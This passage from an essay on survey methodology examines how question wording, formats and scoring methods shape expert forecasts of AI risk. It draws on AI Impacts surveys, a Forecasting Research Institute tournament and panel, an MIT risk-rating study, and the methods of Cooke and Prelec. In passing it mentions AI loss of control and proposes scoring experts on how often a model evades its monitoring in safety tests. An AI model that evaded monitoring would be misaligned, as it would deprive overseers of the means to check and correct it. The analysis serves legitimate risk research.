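4. The pattern of correlations among the traits should be much the same whichever methods the researcher uses.

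Criterion 1 tests convergence and the other three test discrimination. Criterion 3 is often the hardest to meet because of method variance, which is variation in answers due to how a question is asked rather than what it is about. Campbell and Fiske found, in matrices from earlier studies, that many of the measures failed for this reason.

### An invented example with two risks

Suppose 200 experts judge two risks, loss of control over AI systems and deliberate misuse of AI. Each expert gives both risks a probability as a percentage, and also ranks them within a list of twenty AI risks. (The list has to be long. If it held only these two risks, ranking one higher would force the other lower.) The correlations across the 200 experts, counting a place near the top of the ranking as a high score, come out as follows:

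| | Loss of control, percentage | Misuse, percentage | Loss of control, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, percentage | 0.60 | | |
| Loss of control, ranking | 0.55 | 0.30 | |
| Misuse, ranking | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Scores for the same risk correlate at 0.55 across the two methods, so there is some convergence. Experts who give loss of control a high percentage also tend to rank it high. Criterion 2 is also met, because 0.55 is higher than the 0.30 correlation between different risks measured by different methods.

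Criterion 3 fails because two different risks correlate at 0.60 when experts judge them by the same method. An expert's percentage for loss of control predicts her percentage for misuse slightly better than it predicts where she ranks loss of control, so the question format influences the correlations more than the risk does. Criterion 4 needs at least three risks, because two risks form only one pair and leave no pattern of correlations to compare.

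A simple model shows how much the method contributes. Assume that each answer varies between experts for three reasons: their opinion of the risk (a share *t* of the variance), their habits with the method (a share *m*), and chance. Assume also that an expert's habits with percentages are unrelated to her habits with rankings and to her opinions. Let *r* be the correlation between experts' opinions of the two risks.

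- Answers about the same risk by different methods have only the opinion in common, so *t* = 0.55.
- Answers about different risks by different methods have in common only what links the two opinions, so *t* × *r* = 0.30 and *r* is about 0.55. (It is a coincidence that *r* and *t* are nearly equal.)
- Answers about different risks by the same method also have the habit in common, so *t* × *r* + *m* = 0.60 and *m* = 0.30.

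The remaining 0.15 is chance. Method variance has therefore doubled the correlation between the two risks, from 0.30 to 0.60. With percentages, this could happen because some experts write 20% or 30% for anything serious while others rarely go above 5%. Rankings remove that habit because every expert fills the same twenty places, but they allow other habits, such as leaving neighbouring items close together in their original order. A researcher who had collected only percentages could not tell how much of the 0.60 came from the experts' opinions.

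The correlations in the matrix reflect differences between experts, so they would stay the same if every expert's percentages were ten times too high. Even a perfect matrix would therefore support only inferences about what experts believe, not about AI risk itself.

### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts instead tests its questions by giving different wordings to randomly chosen parts of its sample and comparing the average answers. This can reveal that one wording produces much higher answers than another, which a correlation would miss. Because chance decides who sees which wording, a large difference between the groups must come from the question. But since most respondents see only one wording, this design can't show whether the same person would answer both consistently.

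The best-known comparison is between two descriptions of AI that outperforms people at everything. The first, high-level machine intelligence, concerns tasks. The second, full automation of labour, means that someone could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents to both questions were told to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers for 2023, when 1,714 researchers received the question about tasks and 774 the one about occupations. The table compares these answers with those from the rounds before and after. The last column shows the number of years from the survey to the predicted date for all occupations, divided by the same figure for all tasks.

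| Round | Even odds for all tasks | Even odds for all occupations | Gap in years | Ratio of waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

(AI Impacts originally reported 2059 for tasks in the 2022 survey and changed it slightly after cleaning the data.) The 2016 survey also had a gap of more than sixty years. The discrepancy appears again in the most recent round, so it is not limited to old data. The gap in years has shrunk only because both dates have moved closer to the present. In each of these three rounds, researchers expected the automation of all occupations to take about four times as long as the automation of all tasks.

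AI Impacts calculated the published dates by fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. The gap between all tasks and all occupations also appears in the raw 2023 answers, so this processing did not create it. Adamczewski (2024) examined those answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Among respondents who gave the probability of the milestone within 20 years, the median was 30% for all tasks and 2% for all occupations.

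Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know its cause, but they mention several possibilities. Only the question about tasks tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering about all occupations, respondents estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and they name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may lead them to give later dates. Some people may also imagine physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or may answer about adoption despite the instructions.

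AI Impacts could easily test some of these explanations, for example by asking half of the occupations group about full automation before asking about surgeons. If that half's date for full automation moved most of the way towards the date for tasks, the earlier questions would explain most of the gap and the word "occupations" little of it.

### Years, probabilities and odds

AI Impacts also varies the form of the answer. Half of the respondents give the number of years until a milestone is 10%, 50% and 90% likely to have happened. The other half give the probability that it will have happened within a fixed number of years, such as 10, 20 and 50. Both groups see the same milestone and definition.

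In the 2023 survey, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence within 17 years. Those who were given years and asked for probabilities reached 50% at 34 years. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found later dates when the years were fixed. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so their published date of 2047 gives both equal weight.

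Adamczewski found the same thing even in answers about a single familiar job, that of retail salesperson. When AI Impacts asked for the probability that machines could do the job by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When it asked for the year in which the probability would reach 50%, about 85% of respondents gave a year earlier than 2043. Respondents may take the years in the question as a hint about which dates are reasonable, though no one has shown that this is the cause.

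The format matters less than the trend, at least for machine intelligence. Even the later of the two estimates in 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years that AI Impacts obtained in 2022 by combining both formats. A reader can therefore be fairly confident that the researchers who replied in 2023 expected faster progress than those who replied a year earlier. It is much harder to say which date they expected. (This evidence on fixed years and fixed probabilities comes from the surveys of 2016 to 2023, so it does not show how large the difference has been since.)

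Answers to the extinction question are inconsistent across wordings in one important respect, although Grace and colleagues describe them as mostly consistent. Any extinction caused by human inability to control advanced AI is also an extinction caused by AI, so the narrower event cannot be more likely than the general one. Yet in 2023 the mean answer was 19.4% for the narrower event and 16.2% for the general one. The medians were 10% and 5%, and the median for a version of the general question limited to 100 years was also 5%. The difference in means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the 2022 survey found a difference in the same direction. Naming a specific cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine.

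A fourth question asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist and to divide 100% among five possible effects, from extremely good to extremely bad. The worst category, which had human extinction as its example, is broader than extinction. For this reason, and because the technology was assumed to exist, the answers should if anything have been higher than for the general extinction question. The median was 5% for both questions, but the mean for the worst category was 9%, little more than half the mean for the general question. Respondents who would otherwise have given very high numbers may have lowered them to leave room for the other four outcomes.

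Most respondents answered both this question and one version of the extinction question, so AI Impacts could calculate how closely each person's two answers agree. The result would belong in Campbell and Fiske's table.

The largest effect of question format comes from Forecasting Research Institute research that predates 2025. The institute asked members of the public, all college graduates, to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Those who gave odds as "1 in X", after seeing examples of rare events such as a lightning strike, gave a median of 1 in 15 million (Bouchard, 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*). The first median is 750,000 times the second. Grace and colleagues, citing the same research, mention a gap of nearly six orders of magnitude for existential risk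 from AI in particular.

The experiment changed both the scale and the examples, so it doesn't show which mattered more, and either could have a large effect. A person who thinks extinction is very unlikely may still write 1% or 5%, because these look like small numbers and decimals feel strange. The examples of rare events make it natural to give a far smaller answer. But they may also pull people down too far, because someone who has just read about lightning may look for an even lower probability. The result does not show that the lower figure is closer to the truth, or even to what the respondents believed. Many probably had no belief precise enough to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million.

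Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers might be less easily swayed because they work with numbers every day. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI risks seemed to give higher estimates, so examples of other risks would probably not make the group's answers radically lower. This is weak reassurance, because people who are already worried may choose to think more about the subject, and those who have thought about AI may not have compared its risks with those of lightning. Having a random half of the next AI Impacts sample answer in odds, with and without examples, would settle whether these changes sway AI researchers.

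### Whether two wordings measure two things

A defender of the surveys can object that convergent validity requires two measures of the same thing. If "all tasks" and "all occupations" describe different achievements, the dates should differ, and the gap is not evidence of a bad survey. Connacher Murphy, who works on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, has said that people can reasonably dispute whether the two are the same. An occupation may involve more than a list of tasks. A surgeon, for example, also has to coordinate the tasks, switch between them and take responsibility for the result.

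The objection has some force for this pair of questions, but less than it seems to. Coordinating an operation is a task that human workers do, and the definition of high-level machine intelligence covers every task. Read literally, machines that met the definition could also do every occupation, or nearly every one. A distinction that respondents had in mind might explain a difference of a few years, but it is hard to see one that would explain half a century or more.

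The objection that tasks and occupations are separate subjects also cannot explain the difference between fixed-year and fixed-probability answers, because both groups forecast the same event with the same definition. Nor does it explain the difference between percentages and odds, since 5% and 1 in 20 are the same probability. The general and narrower extinction questions do describe different events, but respondents rated the narrower event as more likely than the general one that includes it, which is logically impossible. These results are enough evidence that the form of a question changes the answers, even if tasks and occupations are separate subjects.

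If researchers can explain every disagreement between two questions by saying afterwards that the questions measured different things, no survey can fail a test of convergence. They should therefore decide before collecting the data which questions ought to agree, and how closely. A follow-up study could show the same respondents both definitions and their own two dates, and ask whether they want to change either date. If most kept the gap and could explain it, there would be good reason to treat tasks and occupations as two constructs, but if most brought their two dates together, the original gap would have come from the wording.

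Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and one gave both. He recommends pooling the answers to both questions, which yields a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Pooling would make it harder for readers to choose the date they prefer, and it is consistent with how AI Impacts already pools its two answer formats.

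Pooling two conflicting measurements cannot produce a good one. If one thermometer shows 10 degrees and another shows 30, the average of 20 may be further from the truth than one of the readings. Adamczewski acknowledges in a footnote that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree. The purists seem to be right about the date of full automation. Readers learn more from seeing both dates, with a note that the dates differ because of the question wording, than from the pooled range.

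### The dispute over three scenarios

A similar argument arose in 2025 over a question that had only one version. The Forecasting Research Institute had given its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some modern homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and independently develops cures for cancer. Panel members predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. On average, they predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow.

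Bouchard objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, and that respondents had no option for less. Such a range may suggest to people that stagnation is not worth considering. Murphy, one of the report's authors, answered that the phrase "best matching" allowed anyone who expected less progress to choose the slow scenario, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached it. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, argued that a strong framing effect should also have made the answers inconsistent with those to other questions in the survey, and he didn't think they were.

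Tereick's test is reasonable in principle, since it checks convergence within the survey. But neither side could easily match the three scenarios with the other questions, and no one can tell from one version of a question what answers a different version would have produced. Bouchard pointed out that if AI Impacts had asked only about tasks, no one would have known how much later the dates for occupations would be. Later in 2025 she compared the slow scenario with forecasts from outside the survey. Forecasters on Metaculus did not expect household robots of the kind in that scenario until mid-2032. That supports her complaint for one of the scenario's capabilities, though the robots are probably among the hardest items on the list.

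She had a stronger case when she objected that the institute's report presented the predicted percentages as the probabilities of the scenarios. A share of votes is not a probability. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 51% chance of progress so rapid that the whole panel will choose that scenario, and a 49% chance that no one will. The average share the expert expects is 51%, but the most likely share is 100%, and the question does not specify which to enter. Another expert might be certain that the panel will split 51 to 49. If the first expert enters the average, both will answer 51%, even though the first is very unsure about the future and the second is certain.

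The institute accepted this criticism. By December 2025 it had kept the numbers but reworded its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panel members to choose the rapid scenario. It did not change the range of scenarios, which Murphy largely defended as a compromise between covering every possibility and keeping the survey short. He also said the panel includes experiments on question framing and that the institute would publish more of the results.

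### Twenty-four risks or one level of concern

Discriminant validity has received less attention, although some of the most striking results depend on it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland in which experts rated 24 risks in late 2025, from toxic content to AI-enabled weapons. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, included outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or the global collapse of democracy. The experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming that organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks. MIT's web summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*,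 lists this finding first.

The study warns readers not to combine the chances of its 18 possible catastrophes into a chance of at least one, because the catastrophes are probably related and the experts never estimated that combined chance. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The categories also overlap, so some catastrophes are counted more than once. The study notes that if AI helped terrorists to build a biological weapon, the disaster would fit under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". The definition of "power centralization" also includes greater inequality, which has its own category.

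The answers may also contain method variance, because all of them used the same 100 points and the same five levels. An expert who is generally pessimistic, or who never likes to leave the top level empty, could give every risk 10 or 20 points at that level without thinking much about how the risks differ.

The average answers do vary between risks. The table shows the five that the experts judged most severe overall:

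| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The mean severities are almost the same, and most of the intervals overlap. The chances of catastrophe differ more, so the experts as a group do not seem to have treated all risks alike. But part of this variation may come from who rated each risk. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and their number ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. If weapons specialists are generally more pessimistic than misinformation specialists, weapons will look like a worse risk for that reason alone.

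Differences between averages also don't show how individual experts think. Suppose one expert gives dangerous capabilities 30% and false information 20%, while another gives them 3% and 2%. Both consider dangerous capabilities the greater risk, and the averages will reflect that, but the first expert's estimates are both ten times the second's. If most of the panel differed only in this way, the order of the risks would be informative, but the number of risks above 10% would depend on how high the experts' estimates generally are. If a different answer format halved every estimate, only two of the five risks in the table (dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks) would remain above 10%.

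The experts' answers about a world with "pragmatic mitigations" fit this picture, though they do not prove it. Mean severity fell by a similar amount for every risk, between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale. It would be surprising if affordable measures worked about equally well against toxic content, cyberattacks and the environmental costs of data centres. The experts may have formed a general view of how much mitigation helps and applied it to each risk.

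In the study's second method, all 272 experts saw the full list and chose up to three risks that concerned them most. General pessimism cannot affect the answers much, because optimists and pessimists had the same three choices. The experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (21.6% each). If every expert had chosen three risks at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each risk.

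Three of these five are also among the five most severe, which is evidence that the experts' concern about those three reflects more than a general mood. The methods give different results for other risks, such as overreliance on AI, which was the eighth most common concern but only twentieth by severity. The study suggests that risks outside people's own fields may have been especially salient, or that the severity scale misses something they care about. Both explanations are plausible, and the published averages are not enough to choose between them.

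### What the open data could show

The researchers have put their data online, so others could test how many distinct judgements the 24 ratings reflect. A good analysis would start with the first round, because the experts saw one another's answers before later rounds and their ratings may have converged. For each pair of risks, it would correlate the chances of catastrophe given by experts who rated both. If nearly all the correlations were high, even between risks as different as toxic content and autonomous weapons, each expert's general level of concern would probably explain them. If only related risks were highly correlated, such as false information and disinformation, the experts would be making finer distinctions.

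For some pairs of risks, too few experts would have rated both. The average panel member rated about eight of the 24 risks. If 34 experts rated environmental harm, 58 rated toxic content, and the two choices were independent, only about seven people would have rated both. About 93 would have rated both lack of transparency and governance failure. An analyst could avoid much of this problem by dividing the variation in all the answers into differences between experts, differences between risks, and a remainder. If differences between experts were by far the largest part, knowing who had answered would help predict a rating more than knowing which risk it concerned.

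The analyst could subtract each expert's average from her ratings and check whether the risks she rated furthest above that average are the ones she chose as her top concerns. This would test convergence after removing her general level of concern. Agreement would show that she holds separate opinions about separate risks. Without agreement, the severity ratings would be of little use for setting priorities, which was the purpose of the study.

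A strong general factor could reflect either a habit of using large numbers, which is method variance, or a real belief that bears on all the risks. For example, an expert who believed that AI will soon become far more powerful and that governments will react slowly would have good reason to raise every estimate. The existing data could not fully separate the two explanations. A future round could do so by adding a few risks unrelated to AI whose frequency is well known, such as a large asteroid impact. Experts who also greatly overestimated the asteroid risk would be showing a habit of using large numbers.

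### Estimates for tasks of different difficulty

A smaller study shows what a lack of discrimination can look like in one person's answers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. They considered AI systems that could solve increasingly difficult tasks from two standard tests of hacking ability, and for each level of difficulty they estimated quantities such as the number of attackers, the number of attempts per year and the chance that a given step of the attack would succeed.

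One expert gave the same estimate for every task connected with one of these quantities, whether the AI could solve only the easiest task or the hardest one as well. Another gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, which was the researchers' estimate for a world without useful AI help. Murray and colleagues think this expert may have overlooked the baseline.

These are two odd results among several hundred estimates, and neither is necessarily a mistake. An expert could reasonably believe that the number of criminals in the business depends on profits and policing, so better AI would not change it. Someone could also think that unreliable AI tools would hinder attackers. Most surveys collect only the number, but these experts also had to give their reasons, which are the best way to tell a considered judgement from inattention.

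The other experts' answers rose with difficulty, as expected, but this is not clear evidence of good discrimination either. The experts saw the descriptions of all the tasks together, which Murray and colleagues suggest may have encouraged them to give steadily rising numbers. An expert with no idea how much a harder task matters could still see that it was harder and add a little to the previous answer. Murray and colleagues also obtained estimates from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five different cybersecurity experts. Its answers sometimes fell when the tasks became harder. The model may have failed, or the researchers may have ranked the tasks imperfectly.

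Apparent convergence between the language model and the human experts also depended on the scale. For probabilities, the model's estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, the model's estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. The experts also disagreed with one another far more about quantities than about probabilities. Probabilities leave less room for disagreement because they cannot exceed 100%, so a study that asked only for probabilities would have made the experts and the model look more consistent than they were.

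## Scoring judges when the main question cannot be settled

No one can check an expert's estimate of the chance of extinction, but it may be possible to assess the expert's judgment in other ways. Researchers have tried scoring experts on related questions that resolve within a few years, on test questions whose answers the researchers already know, and against other people's answers in place of the truth. All of these methods produce a score quickly, but drawing a conclusion about extinction from that score requires a further assumption.

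### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the largest test of whether people who predict the near future well have distinctive views about the distant future. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next two years and others about 2100. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and could earn money for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate.

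The two groups disagreed about more than AI. The median specialist gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction from any cause, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. This pattern, like the one in the ratings of 24 AI risks, could be explained by either a general level of concern or a belief that bears on every risk.

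Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed. As evidence, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant but not the near future. The format may also have contributed. One participant recalled that replies to his written arguments often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details.

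The specialists were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which AI risk is a prominent concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The specialists also dropped out at a higher rate (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters). Differences in who joined and who stayed may therefore explain as much of the gap between the medians as expertise does.

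### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. Four concerned AI performance on difficult tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

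| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better results on AI therefore may not mean that they understood technology better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air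 captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public was much less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

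Even so, individual forecasters did not beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggests that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

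### Whether accuracy was related to views on extinction

The institute found that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If accurate forecasters had consistently given higher or lower chances of extinction than inaccurate ones, that would have been some reason to move towards their view.

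This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a noisy measure of skill can hide a real correlation. Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and extinction estimates were 0.3, but only 30% of the variance in accuracy scores came from skill and the rest from luck. The observed correlation would be about 0.3 × √0.3, or 0.16. With 169 participants, chance alone can produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. The tournament could therefore easily have missed a moderate correlation, though it could have detected a strong one.

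More questions would make the accuracy scores less noisy, but the participants most and least concerned about AI risk largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. When two camps give nearly the same forecasts for 2024, the events of 2024 cannot show which of them is right about 2100. For example, if an outcome occurs after the worried camp gave it a 30% chance and the sceptical camp gave it 25%, the result favours the worried camp by a ratio of only 1.2 to 1.

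The four AI questions give only limited support to the specialists' view of the danger, even though the specialists gave higher probabilities both to fast progress and to extinction. All four outcomes depended on the same few years of improvement in language models, so they are closer to one success than to four. Many sceptics also accept that AI will become very capable and doubt only that it will escape control or kill everyone, and the Olympiad result has little bearing on that doubt.

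The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the specialists at 9%. If people's accuracy in 2024 predicts their accuracy in 2030, there will be somewhat more reason to trust short-run records. Even then, no one will have observed how well those records predict accuracy over 75 years.

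### Choosing nearer questions that matter

Organisers could also look for near-term questions on which the camps do disagree. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose asking forecasters for two probabilities of catastrophe, one assuming that some earlier event A happens and one assuming that it does not. They measure the usefulness of A with an evidence ratio, the difference between the two average probabilities divided by the typical disagreement among forecasters within each case. (They also add a small constant to the divisor, which stops the ratio from becoming infinite.)

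Suppose forecasters on average give catastrophe a 12% chance if A happens and 4% if it doesn't, with standard deviations of 5 and 3 points. The ratio is the 8-point gap divided by the average standard deviation of 4, or 2. It is close to zero for an irrelevant event, such as the Boston Red Sox winning the World Series, an example from Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock. A better candidate is whether AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030, which they pair with a later question about very fast economic growth.

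A high ratio shows that forecasters expect an event to change their minds, but it doesn't show that the event makes catastrophe more likely. If all the forecasters wrongly believed that good programming ability leads to loss of control, a programming milestone would have a high ratio but be a poor warning sign. The method also works only if people keep to their conditional forecasts. A sceptic who said in 2026 that a certain event would raise her estimate from 1% to 10% may find reasons to stay at 1% when it happens, though others can then point to her earlier answer.

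### The institute's expert panel

In 2025 and 2026, the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked AI experts for forecasts. The institute can score some of these within months, such as the forecast of 3.4-hour software tasks, but it cannot score the three scenarios until the end of 2030.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were more sceptical than experts on all four AI questions above, but by spring 2026 they expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks two years earlier than experts did. Superforecasters may have updated more than the experts after their earlier mistakes, though the participants and questions also differed. A reader who concluded from the tournament that superforecasters are generally too sceptical about AI might already be making the wrong correction to their forecasts.

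### Cooke's classical model

The tournament's organisers waited for events to resolve. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that doesn't require waiting, called the classical model, which he described in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Experts answer the questions of interest along with seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts do not. The analyst weights each expert by their performance on the seed questions alone, then uses these weights to combine the experts' answers to the questions of interest.

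For each question, an expert gives three numbers. She thinks the true value has a 5% chance of lying below the lowest, a 50% chance of lying below the middle one, and a 95% chance of lying below the highest. Her numbers create four intervals, to which she has given probabilities *p* of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If her probabilities are right, then out of every 20 true values, about 1 should fall below her lowest number, 9 in each of the two middle intervals, and 1 above her highest.

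The calibration score measures how well the actual results fit this pattern. If *sᵢ* is the share of true values in interval *i* and *N* is the number of seed questions, the analyst calculates

D = 2N × Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*)

and finds the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *D* at least this large by chance. (For large *N*, this comes from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.) That probability is the calibration score. It is 1 for a perfect fit and approaches 0 as the fit gets worse.

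An expert could be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so Cooke also measures informativeness. For each question, the analyst takes a range that covers all the experts' answers and calculates Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*rᵢ*), where *rᵢ* is the share of that range inside the expert's interval *i*. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert whose three values are 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15, and one whose values are 10, 50 and 90 scores about 0.04. An expert's information score is the average of these scores over all questions.

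An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, and it is zero if calibration falls below a chosen cutoff. The table shows three invented experts after 20 seed questions, before any cutoff is applied.

| Expert | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 60% |
| B | 2, 8, 7, 3 | 0.27 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 40% |
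| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 | 3.0 | 0.0004 | 0.04% |

Expert C gives the narrowest ranges, but half of the true values fall outside them when only a tenth should. Her high information score can't make up for that, because calibration scores vary by factors of thousands, while information scores usually vary by a factor of a few. With a cutoff of 0.05, she would get no weight. Expert B, whose calibration score is 0.27, may have been unlucky, since a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly about a quarter of the time.

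The weights carry over to an uncheckable question only if experts who are well calibrated on the seed questions are also well calibrated on that question. This is most plausible when the seed questions are on a closely related subject. A 2019 study used Cooke's method to estimate how much the melting ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica will raise sea levels, and its seed questions could concern the same ice. Even there, weighting did not always change the estimates much. For a scenario of strong warming by 2050, the weighted median was close to the equally weighted median.

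### Seed questions for AI risk

Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numbers from experts among the obstacles to modelling AI risk. Seed questions would at least show how large that difficulty is. The experts must be unable to look up the answers, which rules out published test scores. There must also be enough questions to tell skill from luck, and they should not all depend on the same event. If 20 questions all concern language models' test scores in one year, an expert who expected slow progress may get nearly all of them wrong for that one reason, but the calibration score will count each wrong answer as a separate failure.

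Seed questions must also require the same kind of judgement as the target question. Good ones might be about the percentage of runs in which a model evades its monitoring in an unpublished safety test, or the number of companies that will report a certain type of AI-assisted attack next quarter. An expert who predicts such numbers well probably understands how AI systems fail in practice. To predict extinction, she would also have to judge how failures spread, how governments respond and whether people recover, and few seed questions cover these at the relevant scale. Cooke's method also needs experts to give a range for a quantity, whereas extinction is a single event that either happens or does not.

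In the persuasion tournament, weighting participants in proportion to their accuracy would have changed the average extinction estimate little, because the observed correlations between accuracy and those estimates were close to zero. If the correlation were exactly zero, the weighted and unweighted averages would be equal. Cooke's weights are different and might have more effect, but someone would first have to show that the people they weight most heavily are better at judging large risks.

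Seed questions work better for smaller parts of the problem. For example, experts who estimate how much AI helps ransomware gangs could first estimate the results of several unpublished tests with human attackers. These seed questions are similar to the target question, and a later measurement might confirm that accuracy on them carries over to it.

### Prelec's Bayesian truth serum

For some questions there are no seeds and no related outcomes, or the question concerns the respondents' own opinions. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a way to reward honest answers even then. Each respondent chooses an answer and also predicts what percentage of the others will choose each one. A respondent who chose answer *k* receives the score

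ln(*x̄ₖ*/*ȳₖ*) + α × Σ *x̄ⱼ* ln(*yⱼ*/*x̄ⱼ*)

Here *x̄ₖ* is the share of people who chose *k*, *ȳₖ* is the geometric mean of the shares that respondents predicted for *k*, *yⱼ* is this respondent's predicted share for each answer *j*, and α is a positive number that sets how much the predictions count.

The first term is the information score, which is high for answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose a survey asks whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is above 5%, and respondents on average predict 25% yes and 75% no. If 40% answer yes, each of them gets ln(0.40/0.25), about 0.47, and everyone who answered no gets ln(0.60/0.75), about −0.22. The second term rewards accurate predictions and is at most zero. A respondent who predicted 30% yes and 70% no gets about −0.02 from it when α is 1.

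Judges can expect to score better by answering honestly because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Suppose either 60% or 20% of researchers are worried about AI, and everyone considers these cases equally likely before taking their own view into account. A worried researcher then gives the 60% case a probability of 75% and expects half of her colleagues to be worried. An unworried researcher gives the 60% case a probability of one third and expects a third of her colleagues to be worried.

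The worried researcher therefore expects the average prediction to understate how common her view is. If everyone else answers honestly, her expected information score is about 0.11 for an honest answer and −0.19 for pretending to be unworried. The unworried researcher expects about 0.05 for honesty and −0.28 for pretending to be worried. Both should answer honestly even if they think they are in the minority, which would not be true under a scheme that rewarded agreement with the majority.

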